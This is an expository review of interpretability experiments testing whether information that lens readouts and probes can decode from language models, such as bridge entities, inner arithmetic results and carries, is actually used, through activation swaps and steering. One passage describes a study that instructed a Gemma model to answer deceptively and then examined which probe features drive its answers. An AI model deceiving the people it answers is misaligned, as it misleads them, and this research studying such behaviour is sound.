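To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider. The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the model's internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant" at every token position, its top answer changed from 8 to 6.

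They then tried 50 two-hop prompts, replacing the bridge entity in each with a random one from the same category. The answer that fits the new entity became the top choice in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. A model that had only memorized that web-spinners have 8 legs wouldn't be expected to answer 6, so this kind of shortcut can't explain the successes. Some of the failures might be due to such shortcuts or to an imperfect swap.

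The step can be a rhyme the model is about to write rather than a fact. In one example, the model was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "night", and the lens showed "fight" as the upcoming rhyme. Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the model's next word, the one before the rhyme, so the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight".

These swaps might still work by supplying the answer. If the direction for "spider" overlaps with the one for "8", and "ant" with "6", swapping the animals could insert a 6 without the model computing how many legs an ant has. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which the two edits worked. If swapping the intermediate step only inserted the answer, both edits should work at the same depth. Instead, swapping the intermediate step took effect earlier, by a median of about 17%.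 This suggests that the model uses the animal before it computes the number of legs.

In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues kept the edit fixed and changed what came after it, as in the test that turned 27 into 36. They replaced "France" with "China" in prompts that asked for the country's capital, language or continent, and the model gave the correct answer for China each time. If the edit had supplied the answer directly, it would have had to contain all three answers, and the model would have had to pick the right one for each prompt.

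They repeated this with countries, months, animals and number words, asking four questions about each category. The swap made the expected answer the model's top choice in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 of 192 at double strength. This is good evidence that different later steps can read the same value. But the swapped word is already in the prompt, so these trials don't test whether the model uses a value it has computed itself.

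Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. They tended to fail when the original word was only weakly present in the lens. The model may calculate with small numbers elsewhere, or it may represent them along directions that don't match the lens's directions for number words. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, so the lens is less informative about arithmetic than about facts.

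### Which part of a readable step matters

The lens finds directions that affect what a model says, so they may not be typical of how the model represents an intermediate step. To check, Gurnee and colleagues built a probe for each bridge entity without using the lens. The probe for China, for example, was the average activation over prompts that implied China through different clues and asked different things about it, minus the average for all the entities tested.

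They split the resulting direction in two. The verbalizable part is the closest match they could build from 25 lens directions, and it typically explains only 10–15% of the probe's variance. The rest of the probe contains everything else. They then swapped each part separately in 90 two-hop prompts:

| What the swap exchanges | Answers that change to fit the new entity |
|---|---|
| Lens directions of the two names | 60% |
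| Verbalizable part of the probe | 61% |
| Rest of the probe | 28% |
| Rest of the probe, with verbalizable coordinates held fixed | 6% |

Most of the 28% effect disappears when the verbalizable coordinates are held at their original values, which stops later layers from converting the edit into a verbalizable form. This suggests that the edit changes the answer mainly through that conversion, rather than because the model also computes from the rest of the probe.

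In this last test, the two parts conflict because the fixed coordinates still represent the old entity. The answer usually follows the verbalizable part, though the rest of the probe may still contribute when the two agree. Even so, most of a direction that identifies the bridge entity can consist of components with little effect on the answer.

Gurnee and colleagues also removed verbalizable content in general. At each position, across a band of layers, they deleted the ten strongest lens directions, except those for words among the model's ten most likely next tokens. The strongest version of this edit reduced accuracy on the two-hop prompts from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Scores on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions barely changed, so the edit hadn't simply broken the model.

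Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's experiments on its own models. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reports in outside commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues that he replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) adapted the lens to models that process images and text, and their edits also redirected answers to multi-step questions. They found that during one training run, concepts became readable early but only later depended reliably on the question.

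### Readable in one place, used in another

To find out whether a model's use of a readable value depends on the task, Gurnee and colleagues used eight short passages in a language that the prompt never named. They gave the model four kinds of task and swapped the name of the language for another one across the tokens of the question. With a Spanish passage and a swap to French, the results were:

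| Task | No swap | "Spanish" swapped for "French" |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches languages | Yes | Yes |

In the last task, the passage contained a sentence in French, so "yes" was the right answer. Across the eight passages, the swap changed the answer on essentially every trial of the first two tasks and had almost no effect on the other two. Yet the name of the language appeared in the lens output about equally often in all four tasks.

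The model needs information about the language to continue a Spanish passage in Spanish, so it must get that information from somewhere other than the readable name. It may come from the passage itself, which the swap didn't change. But the passage was also available in the first two tasks, where the model still followed the swapped name. Whether the model uses the readable name therefore depends on the task.

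In a related experiment, the model used a value that the lens didn't show. Gurnee and colleagues gave it passages with lines of a fixed width. When it continued a passage, it broke lines at roughly the right column, but no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping every count in the forties for one in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When they asked for the width of a line, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of that number, the swap changed the answer from F to S. The model needs the width in all three tasks, but it seems to put it into words only when the task requires that.

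Shalev Merin found a similar split between two positions in a single prompt. Qwen2.5-7B had to complete "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". The country is the bridge entity, which the model never writes. The test used 1,038 cities in 25 countries, for which the model could name both the country and its capital.

Clamping the directions that encode the country to their values for a different city, at the end of the original city's name, made the model give the other country's capital in 79% of pairs. Replacing the whole activation there did so in 85%, so these directions account for nearly all of the effect. Clamping random directions, or those that encode the city's name, never did. When the clamped values came from a prompt about a person instead of a city, the model still gave the other country's capital in 52% of cases. This suggests that the model represents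 a country in a similar form regardless of how it inferred the country.

At the last token of the prompt, a simple readout identified the country with 92–100% accuracy from layer 12 onward, but clamping the country there never changed the answer. Replacing the whole activation at that token also had almost no effect through layer 20, which suggests that the clamp hadn't simply missed the directions the model uses. After layer 24, the same replacement changed the answer every time, while replacing the activation at the city's name no longer had any effect. The model therefore seems to move information from the city's name to the last token between layers 20 and 24, rather than use the country already readable there.

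This test can't show whether the clamp changes the country or its capital. The word "capital" comes before the city in the prompt, so the activation at the city's name could already contain the capital, and each country has only one. The swap from France to China is more informative here because the same edit gave the right answers to several different questions.

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) found a similar mismatch in a vision transformer they had trained to count black shapes in simple images. The network divides an image into patches, treats them much like tokens, and uses an additional summary token to produce the final answer.

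Huang and Chang used pairs of images, one with two shapes and the other with only one of those shapes. They patched the shared shape's activation from the two-shape image into the one-shape image. In the middle layers, this changed the network's answer from 1 to 2, even though the one-shape image already contained that shape. The activation must therefore carry some information about the rest of the two-shape image. Yet a probe could read the total number of shapes from such patches only weakly. In the last layers, the probe read the total with over 90% accuracy, but patching no longer changed the answer.

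The summary token's activation was also over 90% readable by the middle layers, but patching it worked only in the last layers. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that the other patches are still sending information to the summary token in the middle layers. If so, that information could override whatever an experimenter puts there.

The weakly readable patches may affect the answer because they hold a partial count. In one example, patching a shape from a three-shape image into a one-shape image raised the answer to 2 but never to 3. So the probe may have done badly because it tested for an exact total that the patches didn't hold. These results come from a single network, but Huang and Chang checked them on 20 pairs of images.

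### Does the bridge come before the answer?

Biran and colleagues (2024) found the bridge entity in earlier layers than the answer, and they suspected that models fail when it appears too late. They could read the bridge at the end of the first hop (at "Imagine", for example) in 41–78% of questions, depending on the model and on whether it answered correctly. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge was readable in 46% of the questions the model answered correctly and 46% of those it got wrong. But it first appeared around layer 9 in the successes and layer 12 in the failures, so its timing might separate right answers from wrong ones in this model.

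This is why they tried copying later activations back into earlier layers, a method they call back-patching. The copied activation goes through the layers in between a second time, which gives the model more processing steps without any training. Back-patching could correct between 32% and 66% of failures, depending on the model and position.

The method moves a whole activation rather than replacing one bridge entity with another, so we can't tell whether the bridge was the part that benefited from the extra steps. Biran and colleagues also blocked attention from the end of the prompt to the end of the first hop, seven layers at a time, to find where information moves between them. This can show that the model needs something from the earlier position, but not that it needs the bridge.

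*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) compares silent and written reasoning using only the models' behavior, on questions designed to exclude shortcuts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet combined facts silently only 6.1% of the time, even with a hint to identify the bridge entity internally and use it. Models did much better when they could write out their reasoning. In 96% of the cases where Claude 3.5 Sonnet still failed, it had written the wrong bridge entity. Yang and colleagues suggest that writing the bridge entity helps because it gives the model a clear representation of that entity from the earliest layers.

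Claude Sonnet 4.5 later answered Gurnee and colleagues' 50 two-hop prompts almost perfectly, but those were different questions, so we can't use the two results to measure progress.

More recent work complicates the idea that models resolve one hop after another. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, studied questions with up to four hops in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. They used the same reading method as Biran and colleagues, in which the model describes an inserted activation. This table shows the average layer at which Llama 3 8B's entities first became readable:

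| Hops in the question | First bridge entity, at the end of the subject's name | Final answer, at the end of the question |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

In two-hop questions, the bridge entity appears well before the answer, as in the earlier study. In four-hop questions, the answer appears first. GPT-J shows a weaker version of this in three-hop questions, where the answer appears after the first bridge entity but slightly before the second.

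Liu and colleagues think that the words of a question can trigger likely answers in the model before it has worked through the hops. They kept a question only if the model correctly answered both the whole question and each hop separately. That filter doesn't remove questions the model can answer through a shortcut, so some of the early answers might come from shortcuts.

They also tested whether the early layers matter by adding noise to the subject's name, running the question again, and copying single activations from the noisy run into the normal one. Damaging early activations at the last few tokens reduced the probability of the right answer more than damaging those at the subject in GPT-J, but much less in Llama 3 8B. The early answer therefore seems less important in Llama 3 8B, the model where it appeared most clearly before the bridge. But the noise can damage anything an activation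 contains, so without an edit that swaps the bridge entity, we don't know whether the model computed its answer from the bridge, the early guess or both.

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch to remove the influence of real-world associations. The training text described 500 invented people connected by 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "teacher", and included multi-hop questions. The models had to answer questions about new combinations of these facts.

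The models could learn to answer four-hop questions perfectly, but only with 100 times as many training questions as they needed for two-hop questions. With half that number, they answered 6.3% correctly, even though the training text contained every individual fact. When they were taught shorter chains first, they needed only five times as many questions as for two hops.

Probes could read every entity in a four-hop chain at the last token before the answer. Yao and colleagues then tested each entity by patching. For each hop, they chose a donor question with a different entity at that hop and the same entities at all the others. For the first three hops, the donor therefore had the same final answer as the original question, so the patch couldn't work by bringing in a different answer.

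Changing the first entity had the most effect in the first layer, and changing the second mattered mainly in the second and third. Later entities mattered in progressively deeper layers. This is strong evidence that these models go through the chain in order. However, each patch replaced a whole activation, which could also carry information about the donor's relations. Yao and colleagues also measured only how much the right answer's probability fell, not whether the model switched to the answer the new entity would imply.

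They also proved that some sets of relations require more layers as the number of hops grows. The proof assumes that the model's attention pattern doesn't depend on the person named in the question. For *k* hops, a model with *d* numbers in each activation, *H* attention heads per layer and *p* bits of precision then needs a number of layers *L* of at least

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

For the smallest GPT-2 design at 16-bit precision, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the bound places no practical limit on a four-hop question. It does mean a fixed-size network can't handle chains of unlimited length under these assumptions.

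### Inner results in arithmetic

Inner results can also be read from models doing simple arithmetic, but there is less evidence that models use them. In *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025) gave LLaMA 3.2-3B expressions such as 2 + 3 × 3, where the inner result is 9. In 63.6% of the 4,401 expressions that the model answered correctly, the inner result appeared as the logit lens's top token somewhere between layers 16 and 27.

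Linear probes could recover the inner result much earlier, right after the first layer, but the probes themselves may have combined the digits. The logit lens result is harder to explain this way, since no one trained the lens to do arithmetic.

Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues intervened on the model, but not on the inner result. Switching off attention in the first layer made 95.7% of answers wrong, which is unsurprising because this disrupts how the model processes the whole expression. They also swapped parts of the activations for the plus and times signs to make the model do the operations in the wrong order, which would change the answer to 3 + 4 × 5 from 23 to 35.

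The exchange succeeded in several examples, but the researchers chose which parts to exchange by how much each raised the score of the wrong-order answer, so the edit might only have made that answer more likely. They didn't test whether the same edit gives the right result when a later number changes. They also didn't replace a 9 with another inner result to see whether the model adds 2 to the new value.

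Gurnee and colleagues offer somewhat stronger evidence from Claude Opus 4.5. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the Jacobian lens shows 21, then 42, then 49 as the top token in successively later layers. Activation patching showed that the layers where these values appear are the ones that matter for the calculation. This supports the idea that the model calculates in stages, although their swaps worked worst on number words.

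Models may also handle facts and arithmetic differently. Shalev Merin found that Qwen2.5-7B used the country at the position of the city's name from layer 4 onward, whereas patching experiments on the same model's two-step sums had shown no separate sub-answer being carried forward.

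## Does steering toward a decodable operation make the model carry it out?

In the few experiments that have tested this directly, steering toward a decodable operation did not make the model carry it out. In the experiment closest to the worked example, (7 − 2) × 3, Quirke tried to turn the inner minus into a plus, but the model never gave the answer that addition would give. Steering carries in addition, and steering models at different stages of training, also had little effect. But each experiment tested only certain edits in certain places, and some of those edits might have failed even if the model did use the operation.

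### Turning an inner minus into a plus

Quirke used Qwen2.5-7B and problems of the form (a ± b) × c and (a ± b) + c. To find a direction for the inner operation, Quirke compared the model's average activation on problems with an inner plus and on problems with an inner minus:

d = average activation with inner plus − average activation with inner minus

Quirke then picked the layer where this direction best separated the two operations on new problems, and added the direction to the residual stream at that layer while the model generated its answer. For (7 − 2) × 3, successful steering would change the answer from 15 to 27, the value of (7 + 2) × 3.

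Quirke counted a run only if it met four conditions:

- The model answers enough problems correctly without the edit.
- A check that substitutes the operation in the prompt itself works as expected.
- At some strength, steering toward the operation already in the problem leaves the answer intact.
- At that strength, the edit has a measurable effect on the model's output.

The last two conditions are meant to exclude edits that break the model and edits that do nothing.

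The runs met these conditions, but the model never gave the answer for the injected operation. For (a ± b) × c, the count was 0 of 32 trials when the edit pushed toward plus and 0 of 32 when it pushed toward minus. For (a ± b) + c, it was also 0 of 32.

Zero successes in 32 trials don't prove that the edit never works. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval is the success rate *p* at which 32 failures in a row would still happen 2.5% of the time:

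(1 − p)³² = 0.025, so p = 0.109

Quirke chose in advance to look for a success rate of 30%. The chance of 32 straight failures would be about 1 in 90,000 if the edit worked that often, but about 19% if it worked 5% of the time. The experiment therefore makes a large effect very unlikely but can't exclude a small one.

For (a ± b) × c, the edit clearly affected the output in one direction but had almost no effect in the reverse direction, so those 32 failures provide little evidence about how the model treats the operation. Because the model always wrote its most likely next token, the test would also miss an edit that made 27 more likely without making it the top choice. Quirke tried the experiment on a Llama model too, but the setup failed before any injection, so the result covers only Qwen.

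A more serious gap is that Quirke had no positive control, meaning no one showed that any edit to the residual stream at that layer could switch the operation. *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?* (2026) used questions such as "If today is Monday, then two days later it will be" and fitted edits that turn the activation for one day into the activation for a later day. From layer 28 onward in the 36-layer model SmolLM3, these edits moved the answer by the right number of days in 64–73% of cases. Before layer 22 they had no effect, but neither did the oracle edit, which served as the best case. Quirke may likewise have steered at a layer where no such edit works.

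The same kind of edit did work in two other settings. A function vector raised Qwen's success rate on a comparison task from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, although it couldn't override an explicit instruction to do the opposite. Quirke also trained a tiny transformer to add and subtract, keeping only the last digit. There, steering overrode the requested operation in 94% of cases, compared with 33% for the best random direction. But this result comes from the only one of three training runs in which the model stored the operation compactly enough for the test to apply.

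### Steering a sign the model is about to write

A plus or minus sign is easier to change when the model is about to write it. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026) studied solutions in which a model writes one wrong sign and does the rest of the arithmetic correctly. They replayed each solution up to the wrong sign and subtracted a sign direction from the residual stream. In Llama-3.3-70B, this corrected the sign in 13 of 14 new integration problems where the model had wrongly written a minus. In Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models, it corrected 24–70% of errors, depending on the model and the type of problem.

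The edit changed almost nothing in Phi-4, even though Agarwal and colleagues could locate the sign there just as well. About 15 of Phi-4's layers contribute to the sign, and the model favors its chosen sign by a much larger margin. So even an edit to the next written token can work in one model and fail in another, and we can't predict which will happen from where the model produces the sign.

The successful edits don't show that a model will carry out a different unwritten operation. They control the next token, much as Han and colleagues controlled which candidate a model named next. The test ends when the model writes the sign, before it continues the calculation. When a model answers (7 − 2) × 3 directly, it doesn't write the inner sign.

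### Copying an attention head's output into another prompt

Steering with an average direction can miss an operation that the model represents differently from problem to problem. Copying an activation from a specific prompt avoids that averaging. Quirke copied activations from attention heads whose removal hurt performance on one type of problem more than on the others. The experiments used Qwen, Llama and Mistral models with 7–8 billion parameters, on problems about arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. The full test covered about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and problem type.

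Clock-time problems in Qwen, which ask what time it is some number of hours before or after another time, looked like a promising case. Removing the five selected heads reduced the log probability of the right answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 for other types of problem. For the most important of these heads, restoring its activations over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage, compared with only 6% over the answer. The head therefore seemed to affect the answer mainly while the model was processing the question, which is when the model might select an operation.

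Quirke then copied this head's activations from an addition prompt into a matched subtraction prompt, which made the addition prompt's answer about 3.4 times as likely (a rise of 1.209 in log probability). On its own, this result would suggest that the head had transferred addition.

But copying the head's activations had an even larger effect in the control, where the source prompt asked for the same operation as the target. It raised the log-probability of the source's answer by 1.338, making that answer about 3.8 times as likely. Answers that were impossible or in the wrong format also became more likely. The head seems to carry general information about its source prompt, so the increased probability of the addition answer isn't evidence that the model switched to addition. The head is also in the model's first layer, where it can only combine information from the prompt's tokens, so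 it may be a poor place to look for an operation.

Other heads that passed the earlier tests had almost no effect in the new prompt, or moved the answer the wrong way:

| Model and problem type | Damage repaired by restoring the head over the prompt | Change in log probability of the source prompt's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, digit properties | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparisons, head in layer 8 | 95% | −0.21 |
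| Llama, comparisons, head in layer 6 | 104% | −0.02 |
| Mistral, dates | 102% | +0.001 |

The closest to a positive result came from another Qwen head. Part of its activation distinguishes requests such as "largest" and "smallest", and injecting that part made the source prompt's answer about 25% more likely. The effect grew steadily with injection strength. But the injection changed none of the answers on ten problems where the model was already nearly undecided, and source prompts with the same answer as the target could have a similar effect.

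These results suggest that no single tested head holds an operation that works in every prompt. An operation could still transfer between prompts if it is spread over many heads or held in the blocks that process each position separately.

### Steering a carry

Carries are a harder test because the prompt doesn't contain them. To add 27 and 35, a model using the school method adds 7 and 5 to get 12, writes the 2 and carries the 1. The tens digit is then 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, so the answer is 62. If an edit made the model treat the carry as 0, the answer would be 52.

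Niall Dalton tried this in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, using Olmo-3-7B-Instruct at two stages: after training on example responses, and after its full training, which included reinforcement learning. The edit clamps the activation *h* along the direction *u* that a carry probe uses:

h′ = h + (μ(1−c) − hᵀu) u

Here *c* is the real carry, 0 or 1, and hᵀu measures how far the activation lies along *u*. μ(1−c) is the average position along *u* for examples with the opposite carry. Suppose examples with a carry average 2 along this direction, examples without one average −1, and the activation for 27 + 35 is at 1.5. The clamp subtracts 2.5 units of *u*, which moves the activation to −1 along *u* and leaves everything at right angles to *u* unchanged.

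Dalton applied the clamp at layer 16 or 24 of the model's 32 layers, at one of three tokens: the end of the prompt, two-thirds of the way through the written reasoning, or the end of the reasoning. The test used 73 problems with two- or four-digit numbers, all of which both versions of the model had answered correctly. In each problem, changing the carry would alter just one digit of the answer (62 versus 52, for example).

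Dalton measured how much the clamp raised the log probability of the altered answer relative to the real one, then subtracted the effect of equally large edits in random directions. The average difference was 0.004 at the earlier stage and −0.002 after full training, and both confidence intervals included zero. Even a true effect of 0.004 would change the odds of 52 against 62 by only 0.4%.

Dalton concludes that the probe's direction alone isn't enough to control the answer, but that the model may still use a carry that is spread out or stored nonlinearly.

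The result also calls for caution because the carry was only weakly readable to begin with. At the end of the prompt, the probes averaged 71% and 74% accuracy for the two versions, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. Two-thirds of the way through the reasoning, they reached only 57% and 61%, so there was little to steer. By the end of the reasoning, a model has normally written down the sums for each column and could copy the answer from its own text. The end of the prompt therefore seems the fairest place to test the clamp, but the reported average pools all three positions and could hide an effect there.

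Broader edits didn't reliably work either. Dalton used distributed alignment search to learn which part of the activation to swap between problems with opposite carries. That part covered about half of the activation's dimensions, yet swapping it gave the predicted answer in only 1.6% of 64 new pairs at the earlier stage and 12.5% after full training. Replacing the whole activation at eight tokens just before the relevant column never gave the full predicted answer in another 64 pairs. This last patch might have failed because it was in the wrong location, since the model could still get the carry from text it had already written. A badly chosen direction can't explain the failure, because the patch replaced everything at those tokens.

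*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, describes swaps that seemed to locate the carry in addition problems. But the carry in those problems always matched the tens digit of the answer, so the swaps may have changed that digit directly. The swaps failed completely on problems where the answer didn't depend on the carry in this way. Interventions on the digit circuits in *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) can change one digit of the result, but Dalton notes that these edits failed to adjust carries properly.

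### Readable early in training

A probe may decode information long before the model has learned to use it. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) looked for this delay in Pythia, a family of models with copies saved throughout training. The study covered six model sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points between training steps 1,000 and 143,000. It used four kinds of simple task, some with distracting cues or a wrong answer the model tended to give.

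Xun scored the probes by how often they ranked a positive example above a negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes for every model size scored at least 0.990 from training step 1,000 onward. To test whether the probe's direction affected the answer, Xun added it to the residual stream and measured the change in the right answer's lead over the best alternative. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model size and training step, the change was within the range expected from random directions of the same magnitude.

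Four of the five exceptions were in the first 2,000 steps, and in all four the edit made the right answer less likely. The only improvement outside the random range was in the largest model at step 8,000, and it had disappeared by step 16,000. About two of the 48 comparisons should fall outside this range by chance, so the exceptions are weak evidence of a real effect.

Many of the early failures are unsurprising because the models couldn't yet do the tasks. On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, the 12-billion-parameter model's own answers scored only 0.524 at step 1,000 and reached 0.909 by the end of training. If a model hasn't learned to turn the information into an answer, strengthening that information may do nothing. The later failures are more informative. The 2.8-billion-parameter model's answers reached 0.968 by the end of training, but steering along the probe direction still had no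 detectable effect.

The paper's subtitle says that representations become readable "before they become causal", but in this experiment steering never became reliably effective. The gap between reading and steering lasted through training, so the results don't show that the model later starts using the probe's direction.

### Were the edits too small?

All these failures could be due to edits that were too weak, which is hard to rule out in the Pythia study. At strength 1, steering never changed the right answer's lead by more than 0.016 on the model's internal scoring scale. Random directions typically changed it by about 0.03 in the two largest models, so edits had little effect in any direction.

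Xun replies that the effect stayed flat as the strength increased. That would be a good answer if the range included large edits, but the paper doesn't list the strengths or compare them with the size of the whole activation. It reports only the typical size of the activation along the probe's direction, which in the largest model grew from 0.038 at step 1,000 to 2.16 at the end of training. An edit of size 1 was about 26 times the typical value at step 1,000 but less than half of it at the end, when the model was best at the task.

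Xun also divides the effect on the answer by this typical size and concludes that models increasingly ignore the direction as they train. But if the edit stays the same size while the natural values grow, the ratio can fall even when the model's sensitivity to the direction doesn't change.

Some other steering experiments are easier to compare because they report the edit as a share of the activation's length. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe perfectly distinguished true statements from false ones, but edits of up to 8.6% of the typical activation length had no consistent effect on the model's answers. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, needed an edit of only 0.6% to stop a Gemma model from putting code fences around its output. They added that edit near the end of the network, in a direction that favors one opening token over another.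 A small edit can therefore change what the model writes next, but changing an earlier operation may take a larger one.

Strong edits can also fail to produce the intended change. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tried 29 ways of steering a Llama model away from one kind of reasoning error on medical questions. A probe detected the error with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common class, but none of the edits corrected it. Steering along a direction shared by several kinds of error lowered the model's accuracy by 12.1 percentage points, so that edit was strong enough to affect the answers. Liu suggests that the signal for the error overlaps with information the model needs for the task.

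The objection applies differently to the arithmetic experiments. Quirke's edit was strong enough to disturb the output when applied one way, so weakness alone is a poor explanation for that result. It is still a good explanation for the result of the reverse edit. Dalton's clamp moves the activation about as much as a real change of carry would, which is the right size for testing whether the model normally relies on that direction. But when a probe can barely tell the two carries apart, a change of that size may be too small to affect the output.

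### Could the probes have been reading the prompt?

Quirke's direction might separate copies of the plus and minus signs without capturing the choice to add or subtract. If so, steering along it changes a copy of the sign, but the model can still read the original from the prompt. The experiment is still a fair test of whether this decodable direction controls the operation, but it doesn't test whether the model has another representation that does.

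The same concern is stronger for Pythia. Probes were nearly perfect at step 1,000, when the models' own answers were close to guessing. This suggests that much of the target could be read from the input, as the quotient could in Darade and Thorat's untrained networks. Xun reports no probe on an untrained model or on the input alone, so we don't know how much of the probes' accuracy came from training.

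Copies of the digits could also explain some of the readable carry information. A carry occurs when the digits in a column add up to at least 10, so a linear probe can predict it by giving larger digits more weight. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* used a copy ceiling, but the carry probes had no equivalent, so it is unclear whether they did better than a probe with access only to the digits. If they didn't, there may have been no computed carry to steer.

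### A direction can be good for reading and bad for writing

Even when a model uses a value, the direction a probe reads may be the wrong one to edit. Suppose a model stores each value *s* as two equal numbers, (s, s), so the inner result of (7 − 2) × 3 is stored as (5, 5). A probe reads the first number, while the next layer reads the second and multiplies it by 3.

The probe is always right, because the two numbers always agree in normal use. But if we steer along the probe's direction to change the result to 9, the activation becomes (9, 5). The probe now reads 9, while the next layer still reads 5 and the answer stays at 15. To get 27, we have to change the second number too:

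| Edit | Activation | Probe reads | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 5) | 5 | 15 |
| Add 4 along the probe's direction | (9, 5) | 9 | 15 |
| Add 4 to both numbers | (9, 9) | 9 | 27 |

A probe could end up favoring the first number because the second also varies for unrelated reasons. One standard method for fitting a linear probe sets its weights to

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ − μ₀ is the difference between the two groups' average activations and Σ describes how activations vary within a group. If the averages differ by (4, 4), and the two numbers vary independently with variances of 1 and 100, the weights are (4, 0.04). The probe almost ignores the second number because it is noisy, even though the next layer depends on it. The difference between the averages, (4, 4), is a better direction for steering because it changes both.

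This could help explain the carry and Pythia results, since both experiments steered along probe weights. It explains Quirke's result less well, because that direction was a difference between averages. If the model had stored the operation at that site in the same way for every problem, the edit should have changed the part the model uses as well as the part a probe reads. The edit could still fail if the model takes the operation from somewhere else, or if how it represents the operation depends on the numbers in the problem. For example, if a minus sign raised a coordinate in half the problems and lowered it by the same amount in the other half, the two averages would be equal at that coordinate.

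The directions that probes find are often nearly at right angles to the directions that steer a model. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) reports cosine similarities of only 0.01–0.09 between directions that detect which values a response emphasizes and directions that change that emphasis. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Galeone and colleagues found a similarity of 0.12 between a direction that detects questions about invented places and people and one that makes the model decline to answer them.

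However, a low similarity doesn't prove that a direction can't steer. Galeone and colleagues built two nearly perpendicular directions that both detected invented names almost perfectly. When many directions can detect the same information, any one of them may be far from a direction that works for steering. In their experiments, the angle also didn't predict which behaviors they could steer, so researchers still have to test the edit.

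In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a probe's direction that the model uses. They instructed a Gemma model to answer deceptively when judging whether factual statements were true or false. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into many separate features, gave them 16,384 features. They ranked these features by how closely each matched the probe's direction, and separately by how much a small change in each would affect the model's preference between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

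They then removed different groups of features and counted how often the model's answer flipped. Removing features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13–27% of answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Yet removing the probe-only features changed the probe's reading by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared features. This resembles the example with two numbers, where an edit can change the probe's reading a lot and the answer only a little.

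The shared features had an advantage because Tiwari and colleagues chose them partly for their influence on the answer. But that can't fully explain the result, since removing the features with the highest estimated influence, whether or not they matched the probe, flipped only 5.4% of answers. Edit size doesn't explain it either. Removing the 16 features closest to the probe's direction flipped fewer answers than removing the shared features, even though those 16 made up 13.9% of the activation's length and the shared features only 5.7%.

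The model did rely on parts of the probe's direction. Removing the whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, and removing just 16 shared features had about two-thirds of that effect. But the features that matched the direction most closely were a poor guide to which parts the model relied on.

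## When steering does change the answer, has the model computed from the changed step?

In at least one case, the model has computed from the changed step. Shih and colleagues trained a model to track a changing state, altered that state inside the model, and found that the model applied the next move to the altered state. Function vectors, a more common kind of steering, change the answer nearly as often on the same task, but it is much less clear that they work by changing something the model then computes from.

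### A state that depends on the order of the moves

The model receives a starting state and a list of one to six moves. It writes the state after each move, followed by the final state. Each of the eight possible states has a visible part and a hidden bit. The visible part depends only on which moves are in the list. The hidden bit also depends on their order, so the model has to follow the moves one at a time to get it right.

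Shih and colleagues used two versions of the task, based on the quaternion group and the dihedral group, the only two groups of eight elements in which order matters. The quaternion version is easier to work through by hand. Its states are 1, i, j and k, each with a plus or minus sign. The letter or number is the visible part, and the sign serves as the hidden bit. Each new state is the move multiplied by the old state, using these rules:

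i × j = k, j × k = i, k × i = j

Reversing the factors in any of these products changes the sign, so j × i = −k. Starting from 1, moving by i and then j gives j × i, which is −k, while moving by j and then i gives i × j, which is k.

Now suppose the model has reached −k, and we change the minus to a plus inside the model. The next state should depend on both the edit and the next move:

| Next move | From the original state, −k | From the edited state, k |
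|---|---|---|
| i | j | −j |
| j | −i | i |

An edit that only pushed the model toward writing a minus sign would give the right result in the first row but not the second. This is the same test as changing the 3 to a 4 in (7 − 2) × 3.

### Editing the state

Shih and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on about 11,000 of these problems. They then took activations from layer 12 of 28, at the token where the model writes the hidden bit. For states with the same visible part, they compared the average activation when the bit was 0 and when it was 1. The differences gave them what they call a register, a 16-dimensional subspace of the 3,584-dimensional activation space.

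To change a state s into the state s̃ with the opposite bit, they add the difference between the two averages, keeping only the part inside the register:

new activation = old activation + P(μ(s̃) − μ(s))

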